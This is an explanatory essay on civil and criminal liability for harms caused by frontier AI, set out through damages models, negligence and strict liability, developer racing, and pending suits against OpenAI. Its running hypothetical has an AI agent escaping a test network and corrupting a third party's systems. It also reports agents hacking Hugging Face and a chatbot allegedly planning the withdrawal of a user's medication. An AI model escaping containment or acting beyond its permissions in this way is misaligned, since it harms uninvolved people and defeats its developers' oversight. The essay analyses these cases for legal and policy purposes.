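# Tort and criminal liability for harms caused by frontier AI, and why developers resist tort liability

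## What civil and criminal liability are

Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong or a harm. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, its developer may face two kinds of liability. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets the injured party sue for compensation. Criminal law lets the state prosecute the company or the people who work for it, and lets a court punish them. Much of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

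For a developer, civil and criminal liability differ in who controls the case, what proof is required, and where the money goes. Any explanation of why a company might fight one harder than the other has to start from these differences, which are easiest to see by following a single event through both systems.

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent escapes through a flaw in the test network, reaches the servers of a food wholesaler that has never dealt with the developer, and corrupts the software that runs the cold store. The wholesaler spends $100,000 on restoring its systems and throws away $300,000 of spoiled stock. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a much larger version, in which a model under test writes a computer worm that escapes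 and spreads to millions of machines.

### The civil path

The wholesaler decides whether to sue. It needs no official's permission and often no money in advance. American tort lawyers commonly work for a contingent fee. They take around a third of the award if the client wins and nothing if the client loses, according to CALI's law-school textbook *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*. The wholesaler can also stop when it likes by accepting a settlement, and most viable tort claims end that way. State law governs the suit. Judges have made most of that law case by case, so the United States has fifty closely related versions.

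What the wholesaler must prove depends on the type of claim. The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the example of a surgical team that leaves a clamp in a patient's abdomen. Nobody on the team meant to do it, but that is no defense. The wholesaler would have to show that a reasonably careful developer would have closed the gap in the test network, and that the gap led to its losses.

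Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a dynamite blast whose rubble hits a bystander and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. Courts apply this rule mainly to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires among other things that such an activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm (reproduced on Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* page). The Washington Supreme Court put public fireworks displays in this class in a case against a company called Pyrodyne (reproduced in RVCC's *Introduction to Tort Law*). It held Pyrodyne strictly liable even if, as the company argued, someone else's negligence had intervened. If a court treated the testing of AI agents the same way, the wholesaler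 would not need to show any fault with the test network. However, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are slow to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

Products liability is the part of tort law that covers harm from defective products. The defect can be in manufacture (a ladder with a cracked rung), design (a ladder too narrow to stand steadily) or warning (a ladder sold without a stated weight limit). LexisNexis' *Understanding the Interplay Between Strict Liability and Products Liability* describes these claims as strict liability in most states, so a manufacturer may have to pay for the cracked rung even if its inspectors did everything right. Van der Merwe and colleagues think "strict" is a loose description, since products liability mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Under either description, products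 liability fits the wholesaler's case poorly, because the developer had not yet sold the agent to anyone.

Other torts are intentional. Someone who deliberately scratches another person's laptop screen commits trespass to chattels (movable property). The wholesaler could bring such a claim if an engineer had aimed the agent at its servers, but not if the agent had merely escaped.

The ordinary standard of proof in all these claims is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the wholesaler must show that its account is more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that society has little concern with the outcome of a private dispute over money, so the two sides share the risk of a mistaken verdict roughly equally. Some states require "clear and convincing" evidence, a middle standard, when the plaintiff alleges fraud or something else close to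 a crime.

If the wholesaler wins, the court will award it compensatory damages, which is money to cover its loss. Here that is $400,000, of which the lawyer might keep about $130,000. The court may add punitive damages, which also go to the plaintiff but are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Most states allow them only for malicious or outrageous conduct, so a merely careless developer would seldom have to pay them. They can be very large. When Pennzoil sued Texaco for wrecking its agreement with Getty Oil, the jury awarded $7.53 billion in actual damages and another $3 billion in punitive damages.

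A developer's insurer may end up paying the damages. In California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, section 533 of the Insurance Code lets an insurer refuse to cover a loss that its client caused by a wilful act, but not one caused by the client's negligence. A policy can therefore cover harm from a careless test, but is much less likely to cover the deliberate wrongdoing that attracts punitive damages.

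### The criminal path

The wholesaler can report the incident to the police or the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but a public prosecutor has wide discretion over whether to charge anyone. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the car company and instead charged the distracted backup driver, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts. Federal prosecutors indicted FedEx in 2014 over shipments for illegal online pharmacies, then asked the judge to dismiss the charges four days into the trial without explaining why. A victim could not have forced a verdict in either case.

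Most crimes require both a wrongful act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector had been convicted for taking and selling rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range. He said he had thought they were abandoned, but the trial judge held that this was no defence and would not let his lawyer argue it to the jury. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury had to decide whether he had meant to steal. The Court recognised an exception for "public welfare offenses", mostly breaches of health and safety regulations with modest penalties, for which the forbidden act alone can be enough.

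For the wholesaler's servers the obvious federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. Congress graded its damage offences by state of mind:

- Knowingly sending a program or command, and so intentionally causing damage, carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence if the harm is serious enough. A loss of $5,000 within a year suffices.
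- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and so recklessly causing damage, carries up to five years on the same condition.
- Intentional access that leads to damage and loss, with no recklessness about the damage, carries up to one year for a first offence.

Even the mildest of these offences requires intentional access. An engineer who pointed the agent at the wholesaler's servers "to see what would happen" could be guilty of the reckless version. The engineers who left a gap in the test network did not intend any access, so on these facts they have committed none of the three offences, although their employer may well owe the wholesaler $400,000 in tort. Charging the agent would make little sense either. Just Security calls the result an accountability gap, with real victims and real damage but "no obvious person to punish".

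The prosecutor must also prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that constitutional due process requires this. The Court reasoned in *Addington* that a criminal defendant has so much at stake that society should bear almost the entire risk of error, even though some guilty defendants will go free.

After a conviction, the court can impose prison, a fine or both. Maximum prison terms under section 1030 range from one year for simple trespass to life for intentional damage that causes death, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the U.S. Congress. The court must also order the offender to forfeit to the United States any proceeds of the crime and any personal property used to commit it. Fines also go to the government. Any compensation the victim gets from the criminal case comes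 as restitution, an order to repay the losses the crime caused, and depends on the prosecutor winning.

Section 533.5 of the California Insurance Code forbids insurance policies from covering a fine, penalty or restitution in a criminal case. But a California appeals court decided in 2013 that the section did not stop an insurer from paying to defend a surgeon against federal charges over a liver transplant, according to *California State Law Does Not Bar Defense for Federal Prosecution*.

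### Companies as defendants

A company can be a defendant in a criminal case as well as a civil one. Section 1030 expressly defines "person" to include firms and corporations. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* explains that, under federal law generally, corporations may be guilty of crimes their employees and agents commit, from food and drug violations to securities fraud. This liability is based on respondeat superior, the rule that a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their work.

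Indiana charged Ford itself with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company. Courts cannot imprison a company, so they punish a guilty one mainly through financial penalties. Prosecutors can also charge the company's staff. The Justice Department's *Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a 2003 policy memorandum, advises prosecutors not to treat a corporate conviction as a substitute for convicting individuals, on the ground that individual liability may be the strongest deterrent.

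### The two regimes side by side

| | Tort claim | Criminal prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured party | A public prosecutor |
| Who can end it early | The injured party, by settling | The prosecutor, by dropping the charges or agreeing a plea |
| Standard of proof | Preponderance of the evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| State of mind | None for strict liability; carelessness for negligence; intent for intentional torts | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness; none for some regulatory offences |
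| Is harm necessary? | Yes, for negligence and strict liability | Not always: an attempt can be a crime |
| What the court can order | Compensatory damages, sometimes punitive damages, sometimes an injunction (an order to do or stop something) | Prison for individuals; fines, forfeiture and restitution for individuals and companies |
| Who receives the money | The injured party, less the lawyer's fee | The government, except for restitution |
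| Insurance (California) | Can cover negligence but not wilful acts | Cannot cover fines, penalties or restitution |

The same act can lead to both civil and criminal liability. A driver who causes a bad crash may face both a prosecution and a negligence suit. Section 1030 itself provides for both, since Congress gave victims of the crime two years to sue the violator for compensatory damages. The wholesaler would gain little from that right, because it would still have to prove a violation, which involves intentional access, and Congress barred claims under the section for negligent software design. To sue for carelessness, it would have to rely on its state's tort law.

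### Civil penalties

A state attorney general can also sue a company for a civil penalty, which is an amount that a statute sets for violating it. People often confuse these suits with tort claims because they are called "civil" and end in a payment. The attorney general sues on behalf of the public, and the penalty doesn't have to depend on anyone's loss. Hinshaw's *Evaluating the Insurability of CCPA Fines Assessed by the California Attorney General* quotes an earlier wording of California's consumer privacy act, which set a penalty of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation and allowed only the attorney general to recover it. Under that wording, ten thousand intentional violations could cost a company $75 million even if no customer lost money, and the penalty would not compensate any customer who did.

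Unlike a criminal fine, a civil penalty follows a civil judgment rather than a conviction, so nobody goes to prison. The government also does not ordinarily have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

For insurance purposes, though, California treats some civil penalties like criminal ones. Section 533.5 also covers suits by public prosecutors under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws. *No Duty to Defend Claims Brought by California Attorney General* describes one such suit, in which the attorney general sought injunctions, restitution and civil penalties from the retailer Adir. Adir's insurer, Starr, was defending the case but stopped after the attorney general's office wrote to it in March 2019 that it was violating the section, according to the court opinion in the *Adir Cert Petition Appendix* (2021). A developer facing a similar suit in California would have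 to pay both the penalty and its legal fees itself.

### Rules that apply before any harm

A company owes damages only after someone has suffered a loss, although the prospect of paying them may change what it does beforehand. Other rules apply before any loss occurs. A licensing rule would require the developer to get permission before building or releasing the agent. An audit rule would have outsiders inspect the test network, and a disclosure rule would require the developer to publish, for example, its safety plan or test results. Road traffic law has long combined the two approaches, since a driver needs a licence before setting out and owes damages after a crash.

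A developer that breaks a rule of this sort can face a penalty even if its agent never escapes. If the agent does escape, the wholesaler could cite a failed audit in its own suit, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Obeying every regulation is weaker evidence of reasonable care, and a developer that has done so can still lose unless the legislature has provided otherwise, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

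Some crimes require harm, and others do not. The reckless homicide charge against Ford required the three deaths. Massachusetts courts in the 1860s convicted sellers of adulterated milk without proof that they knew it was adulterated. *Morissette* cites those convictions among the early public welfare offences, many of which punish a person for creating a danger, whether or not anyone is harmed. A legislature could create an offence of that kind for AI testing, and it would apply to the developer's faulty network before the agent had accessed any server.

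## How the prospect of damages changes a developer's precautions

Damages prevent harm only if the prospect of paying them makes a developer take more care beforehand. Long before AI, judges had to decide how much care people ought to take, and economists have built a simple model based on one judge's answer.

### The Hand test and Shavell's model

The answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge shared the blame for the sinking. In January 1944 the barge, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but their crews didn't know it was leaking because the bargee who should have been looking after it had gone ashore the day before.

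Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if "B is less than L multiplied by P". Because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, the court held that the owner should have kept someone on board during daylight working hours, and left it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not put figures on the three variables.

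Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of tort law, writes the same comparison as a sum. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precaution, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *H* the harm an accident would do. Precautions and accidents both cost society something, so the best level of precaution is the one that makes this total smallest:

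*x* + *p(x)H*

The firm instead adds *x* to the damages it expects to pay. Liability gives the firm the right incentive when the same level of precaution minimizes both sums.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent service that could malfunction and do $2 billion of damage to businesses that are not its customers. Without precautions, the chance of this is 2% a year. Spending $10 million a year on monitoring cuts the chance to 0.8%, and spending $25 million cuts it to 0.5%. These figures are invented. The table shows yearly costs in millions of dollars.

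| Precaution | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to the firm: no liability | Cost to the firm: strict liability | Cost to the firm: negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 16 | 26 | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 35 | 25 |

Society's costs are lowest with the $10 million precaution, even though it leaves a 0.8% chance of disaster every year. The $25 million version is safer, but the extra $15 million prevents only $6 million of expected harm.

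With no liability, the developer's cheapest option is to spend nothing on precautions, and other businesses bear an expected loss of $40 million a year. This is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it as a reason why AI companies may invest too little in reducing harm. Shavell notes that a firm's own customers can put pressure on it by paying less for a product they know to be risky. The businesses in the example can't do this because they buy nothing from the developer.

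Under strict liability the developer's costs are the same as society's, and it spends $10 million.

Under negligence, a court first has to decide what reasonable care required. The Hand test gives the right answer if the court compares the cost of each additional precaution with the expected harm it removes. The first $10 million removes $24 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. The next $15 million removes only $6 million, so reasonable care does not require it. Comparing the total cost of $25 million with the total expected harm of $40 million would wrongly require the most expensive precaution. A developer that spends nothing can expect to pay $40 million in damages, while one that spends $10 million owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the developer spends the $10 million.

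Both rules therefore lead the developer to take the same care, a result Shavell credits to J. P. Brown in 1973. But if the accident happens despite the $10 million precaution, the businesses receive compensation only under strict liability.

The court also has more to determine under negligence than under strict liability, where it only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it has to work out the right level of care and find out what the developer did. If it sets the wrong standard, the developer may spend too much or too little on precautions. The developer would comply with a $25 million standard, because that is slightly less than the $26 million it would expect to lose by spending $10 million on precautions and being liable. If the standard were zero, the developer would spend nothing.

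Courts also cannot observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, to use Shavell's example. A developer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read the logs of what its agents have done. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to take care that no court will observe, but negligence does not.

### When some harms go unpaid

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer pays for every harm for which it is liable. In practice, some victims never find out who harmed them. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

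Other victims don't sue because a lawsuit is too expensive. Shavell imagines a harm of 100 that is certain to happen unless the injurer takes care, and a victim who would have to spend 200 to sue. The victim wouldn't sue, so the injurer takes no care. If the injurer expected a suit, it would spend 1 on care and cut the probability of harm to 1%. Expected total costs, including the victim's legal costs, would fall from 100 to 4.

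Suppose only one harm in four leads to payment. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages fall to $10 million with no precaution, $4 million with the $10 million precaution and $2.5 million with the $25 million one. Adding the cost of the precaution gives totals of $10 million, $14 million and $27.5 million. The developer now does best by spending nothing, and expected harm returns to $40 million a year.

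Shavell would remedy this by dividing the award by the chance that the developer has to pay it. With a one-in-four chance, the court would award $8 billion for the $2 billion harm. Expected damages return to $40 million, $16 million and $10 million, and the developer again takes the $10 million precaution.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts in most states instead ask whether the conduct was malicious or outrageous. Either test could justify punitive damages against a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. But a developer whose carelessness was ordinary and whose harms were hard to trace would owe punitive damages only under Polinsky and Shavell's test.

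*Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, accepts the model but argues that the multiplier is "almost never necessary" for optimal deterrence, because other remedies, often much smaller, could also work. In the worked example, any award above about $3.3 billion would lead the developer to take the $10 million precaution again, since it has only three options. But with an award of that size, its expected payments would still be well below the expected harm, which matters when it decides how many services to run.

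When some harms don't lead to payment, negligence preserves the incentive to take care somewhat better than strict liability does. A developer that takes due care owes nothing under negligence, so its expected damages drop sharply when it meets the standard. In the example, the developer takes care under negligence as long as more than 25% of harms lead to payment, compared with about 42% under strict liability.

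If a developer could pay only $500 million of the $2 billion, its expected payment would be the same as if it paid in full a quarter of the time, and a larger award would not increase it.

### How much risky activity

A developer chooses both how many risky things to do and how carefully to do them. Suppose it could run three separate agent services, each with the risks and precautions described above. They would earn $60 million, $30 million and $15 million a year before the cost of precautions. Assume for now that nobody else benefits from them. Each costs society $26 million even with proper care, so the first two are worth running and the third is not.

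Under negligence, a careful developer pays only the $10 million for precautions on each service, so it runs all three. The third earns it a $5 million profit while exposing other people to $16 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for the expected harm, which raises the cost of each service to $26 million, and it drops the third.

This difference is the main economic argument for strict liability, which Shavell (1980) first developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Courts could in principle ask whether a careful developer would have run the third service at all, but Shavell suggests that they rarely do because the right amount of an activity is hard to determine. A jury can hear evidence about whether the monitoring was adequate, but it would struggle to say whether a company should have trained four models that year instead of five.

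When a firm sells a product, strict liability adds the expected cost of harm to the price, so customers buy less of a dangerous product. Under negligence, the price doesn't include that cost, so the firm sells too much.

AI developers often sell access to their models to other companies, which build their own products with them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this arrangement. Making the provider of the underlying model liable raises investment in safety directly but can also lower it indirectly, and which effect is larger depends on the nature of the costs. In one case, the provider recovers the cost of its liability through higher access fees, and nobody's investment changes.

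Strict liability can also weaken victims' incentive to take precautions. If the food wholesaler whose cold store failed could always recover its full loss, it would have no financial reason to buy a backup controller. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims. This gives the wholesaler a reason to buy the backup, but not to store less food in buildings that depend on vulnerable software. Shavell concludes that strict liability is better where the injurer's level of activity matters more than the victim's. That seems to be the case when a developer releases agents among strangers who have never heard of it.

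American courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Frontier AI development might count as uncommon anyway, because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, only a few firms do it.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI. Weil argues that the core problem is an externality, and that the textbook solution is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it.

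Weil's main argument is that strict liability requires a court to know less about precautions than a regulator would need to. A regulator who wanted to order the $10 million precaution would have to know that it existed, what it cost, and how it compared with the alternatives. A court applying strict liability could wait for the harm and measure it, leaving the developer to find the cheapest way of avoiding it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that most of the expertise is inside the companies and that even they don't know how to build safe systems. He wants a company with doubts about a model to consider waiting six months for better tools to inspect it, which would be hard to write into a rule in advance.

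Weil also thinks rules are good at spreading established safety practices but poor at getting companies to look for new ones. Suppose research could uncover a further measure that costs $3 million a year and cuts the remaining risk from 0.8% to 0.4%. A strictly liable developer would save $8 million a year in expected damages by using it. A developer under negligence would save nothing, because it already meets the standard and courts would not expect a method that nobody had discovered.

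A tax on risk would also make developers pay for the danger they create. Weil and Arnold (2025) explain why they prefer liability in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about frontier models. They compare AI with climate change, where officials can measure carbon dioxide emissions but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. They expect that people will usually be able to trace an AI harm to a particular system, but that nobody will be able to measure that system's risk beforehand. They add that liability needs less political agreement, since a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated pays damages only if it is wrong.

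Van der Merwe and colleagues, to whom Weil was replying, would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulators arrive and to play a supporting role afterwards. They agree that it adapts well to new technology. They also think it may be harder for industry to capture, because many courts in many states decide the cases. But they doubt that it can carry the main load:

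- Some harms, such as interference in an election, do not translate easily into the injuries and property damage that courts compensate.
- A final judgment can come years or even decades after the claim, and most viable claims settle, so courts make new law slowly.
- Judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to assess a developer's care, and many of the experts who could help them have close ties to the companies.
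- Deterrence depends on how dangerous the developer believes its own system to be.

The worked example illustrates the last doubt. A developer that believed its risks to be a quarter of their true size would expect to pay a quarter of the true damages, so it would spend nothing on precautions even under strict liability. The companies most eager to release models could then be the ones that most underestimate the risks. Weil accepted on AXRP that liability alone would put less pressure on a company whose leaders dismiss the danger. He proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to assess and price the risk.

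On speed, he also argues that legislatures could set the liability rules in advance, and that developers change their behaviour because they expect to pay damages, before any court rules. On expertise, he replies that strict liability means courts don't have to decide what reasonable care required, which is a difficult technical question.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even under strong regulation, and Weil accepts that some direct regulation may be justified, for example for models that developers release for anyone to modify. His argument about knowledge is good, but it supports strict liability much more than negligence, the rule courts usually apply. A court applying negligence has to identify the right precaution, which Weil doubts regulators can do well, although the court decides later and with more facts. He is therefore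 mostly arguing for changing the law, as he says himself.

For now, tort law has a large gap to fill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI development.

### Benefits the developer does not capture

Van der Merwe and colleagues raise another objection, specifically to strict liability. AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer for them. If the developer must pay for all the harm but receives only some of the benefit, it may abandon projects that would have been good for everyone.

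The third service, which earns the developer $15 million a year, shows how this could happen. Suppose that it also helps university scientists make discoveries worth $40 million a year to the public. The total benefit is then $55 million against a cost to society of $26 million, so the service is worth running. A strictly liable developer still cancels the service, because it compares only its own $15 million with the $26 million. Under negligence, it compares $15 million with $10 million and goes ahead.

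Weil replies that outside benefits do not by themselves justify exempting a company from liability for the harm it causes. If the public gains from a service, the government can reward those gains directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, any subsidy above $11 million would save the service, and the developer would still take the $10 million precaution. Exempting the developer from liability would also save the service, but the developer would drop the precaution, and society's net gain would fall from $29 million to $15 million. The exemption would also protect services that had no outside benefits.

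The reply is convincing against immunity, but less so against negligence, which produces the same $29 million without costing the taxpayer anything. A subsidy also requires an official to estimate what the discoveries are worth, and Weil's own case rests on how little officials know. He points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, but admits that people can reasonably dispute how well it targets them. Where the outside benefits are large and unsubsidised, strict liability could deter too much, though only evidence can show how often that happens to real companies.

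### When developers race each other

Unlike the developer in the example, frontier developers have rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which the largest reward goes to the company that finishes first. One company speeds up by spending less on safety, and the others do the same to keep up. In the worst case, they cut safety spending so much that the race is barely worth winning.

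The strength of this pressure depends partly on how much each firm minds losing to the others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models this as "enmity". With five evenly matched firms, a firm that cares only about its own victory values a safe outcome a fifth as much as a firm that is equally happy for any of them to win.

Liability changes the race but does not necessarily end it. Suppose two developers each run the original service, and the $10 million precaution also delays its release. If one takes the precaution and the other doesn't, the careless one gains a lead worth $20 million at the careful one's expense. Under strict liability, the yearly costs are as follows:

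- If both take the precaution, neither gains a lead and each has costs of $26 million.
- If only one takes it, the careful developer's costs are $46 million. The careless one expects to pay $40 million in damages but gains $20 million from its lead, so its net cost is $20 million.
- If neither takes it, each has costs of $40 million.

Each developer saves $6 million by skipping the precaution, whatever its rival does. So both skip it, although each would be $14 million better off if both took it. Strict liability makes them pay for the harm to outsiders, but it doesn't make either of them pay for overtaking the other. An award of more than $2.5 billion for the $2 billion harm would lead both to take the precaution, but the court would have to know how much a lead over the rival was worth.

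Negligence does better here because a careful developer owes no damages. Taking the precaution therefore costs it $10 million less than skipping it, whatever its rival does. But this result depends on what the court counts in B, the burden of the precaution. A developer could argue that B includes the lost lead, so that the precaution costs $30 million and prevents only $24 million of harm. If the court agreed, skipping the precaution would not be negligent. And if the lead were worth more than $30 million, which seems plausible for frontier AI, the threat of a negligence claim would not be enough to make the developer take the precaution.

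According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), the effects of liability in traditional economic models depend surprisingly little on how competitive the market is. Those models assume that customers bear the risk and pay less for dangerous products, so they leave out harm to strangers. The results of later models vary more, but they generally show that some liability brings care closer to the right level.

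*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger that each AI firm imposes on everyone else from the race to be first. Damages mainly address the danger. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

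A developer can also increase risk by speeding up its rivals. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. The victim could sue OpenAI, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. For this problem, Weil himself looks beyond tort law to international coordination and antitrust exemptions that would let competitors agree to slow down.

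## What an injured party must prove against a frontier developer

The threat of damages makes a developer more careful only if injured people can win their cases. To win a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove all five of these things: the developer owed them a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach in fact caused the harm, the link between the breach and the harm was close enough for the law to count (proximate cause), and the loss was of a kind for which courts award damages.

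Courts have only recently begun to apply these rules to frontier models. Most of the suits concern chatbots, and news reports up to December 2026 record no jury verdict for or against a chatbot's maker. Families suing OpenAI were still finding out whether the law could hold it responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). So far, courts have mostly decided which claims may go ahead and in which court.

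### Duty

American courts generally impose a duty of care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury or damage to property. The food wholesaler whose stock spoiled could probably show that the developer owed it this duty, even though the two had never dealt with each other.

A developer's duty to the victims of its users is less clear. The common law does not ordinarily require one person to protect a stranger from another, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

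Several families are suing OpenAI over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. According to Edelson PC, a law firm representing some of the families, OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, and about twelve employees had seen an imminent risk of serious harm. The families allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled these employees, and that the company banned the account without telling the police. The shooter then opened another account.

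If that is true, OpenAI knew about a particular dangerous person, as the psychologist did. But it was not treating her, so a court may hesitate to give a software company a therapist's duties. Those duties would also give the company a reason to read more of what its other users write.

### Breach

A court can judge a surgeon's care by comparing it with what other surgeons do, but frontier developers have no settled standard of practice, and their methods change with each generation of models.

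Weil expects courts to look at whether a developer took precautions that are already well established. If OpenAI did all the standard testing before a release and a criminal then got around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, he thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He also doesn't expect a court to ask whether OpenAI should have trained the model at all, just as a court doesn't ask after a car crash whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

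Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply radios. A plaintiff could argue that all frontier developers test too little, but would have to identify the missing test and show that it was worth its cost.

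Plaintiffs have therefore looked for carelessness that a jury could recognise without having to decide what counts as good AI testing. One method, called negligence per se, is to show that the developer broke a statute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion involving eight cases, four of which use this theory.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication to zero. According to Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), her parents claim that OpenAI was in effect practising medicine without a licence, which California law forbids.

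An injured party can also show that the company hurried. Florida alleges that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to beat a Google launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A juror without technical training can see why that might be careless.

Explaining a model's behaviour is also difficult. Florida's lawyers treat this as evidence against OpenAI, accusing it of providing a service "without fully knowing how it works", as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). But the difficulty can hurt the plaintiff too. The wholesaler knows that an agent corrupted its software, but not which training decision made that likely or whether a better test would have revealed the problem. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each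 side must hand over relevant documents, would give it the developer's logs, but even with those it might be unable to explain what the agent did.

### A malfunction rule

The law already helps some plaintiffs who can't show exactly what went wrong. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless. Products liability has a similar rule, called the malfunction doctrine. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part.

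Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule like this for negligence claims about AI models. The plaintiff could reach the jury without any other evidence of breach in either of two situations:

- The model behaved in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime.
- The model's behaviour clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect from a safe system.

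A person who broke into the wholesaler's servers and corrupted its software would be committing a crime. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the judge therefore couldn't throw out the wholesaler's claim for lack of evidence about the test network. The same would apply to a claim by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data and whose systems OpenAI's agents hacked in 2026. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful, and the plaintiff would have to prove causation and loss.

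The inference behind the rule is hard to apply to AI models. A barrel falling out of a window is good evidence of carelessness because barrels seldom fall when people are careful, but nobody knows whether models seldom misbehave when developers are careful. Weil describes AI alignment, the task of making systems act as people intend, as an unsolved technical problem. If he is right, some careful developers will produce models that do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and the misbehaviour will be weak evidence of negligence. Juries might then impose something close to strict liability on developers they dislike.

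The rule is easier to defend as a way to obtain evidence. The developer has the test results and knows what precautions it took, while the wholesaler's only evidence is the broken cold store. A developer facing a jury has a strong reason to produce its records.

It is less clear how the rule would apply to a model that does exactly what a criminal user asks. A human assistant who knowingly helped with a fraud would be guilty of a crime, so the model's behaviour seems to fall under the rule. But the developer would answer that nothing malfunctioned and that the user was to blame.

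### Cause in fact

The plaintiff must also show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In California, where families have brought most of the suits against OpenAI, courts instead ask whether the carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The two tests usually give the same result.

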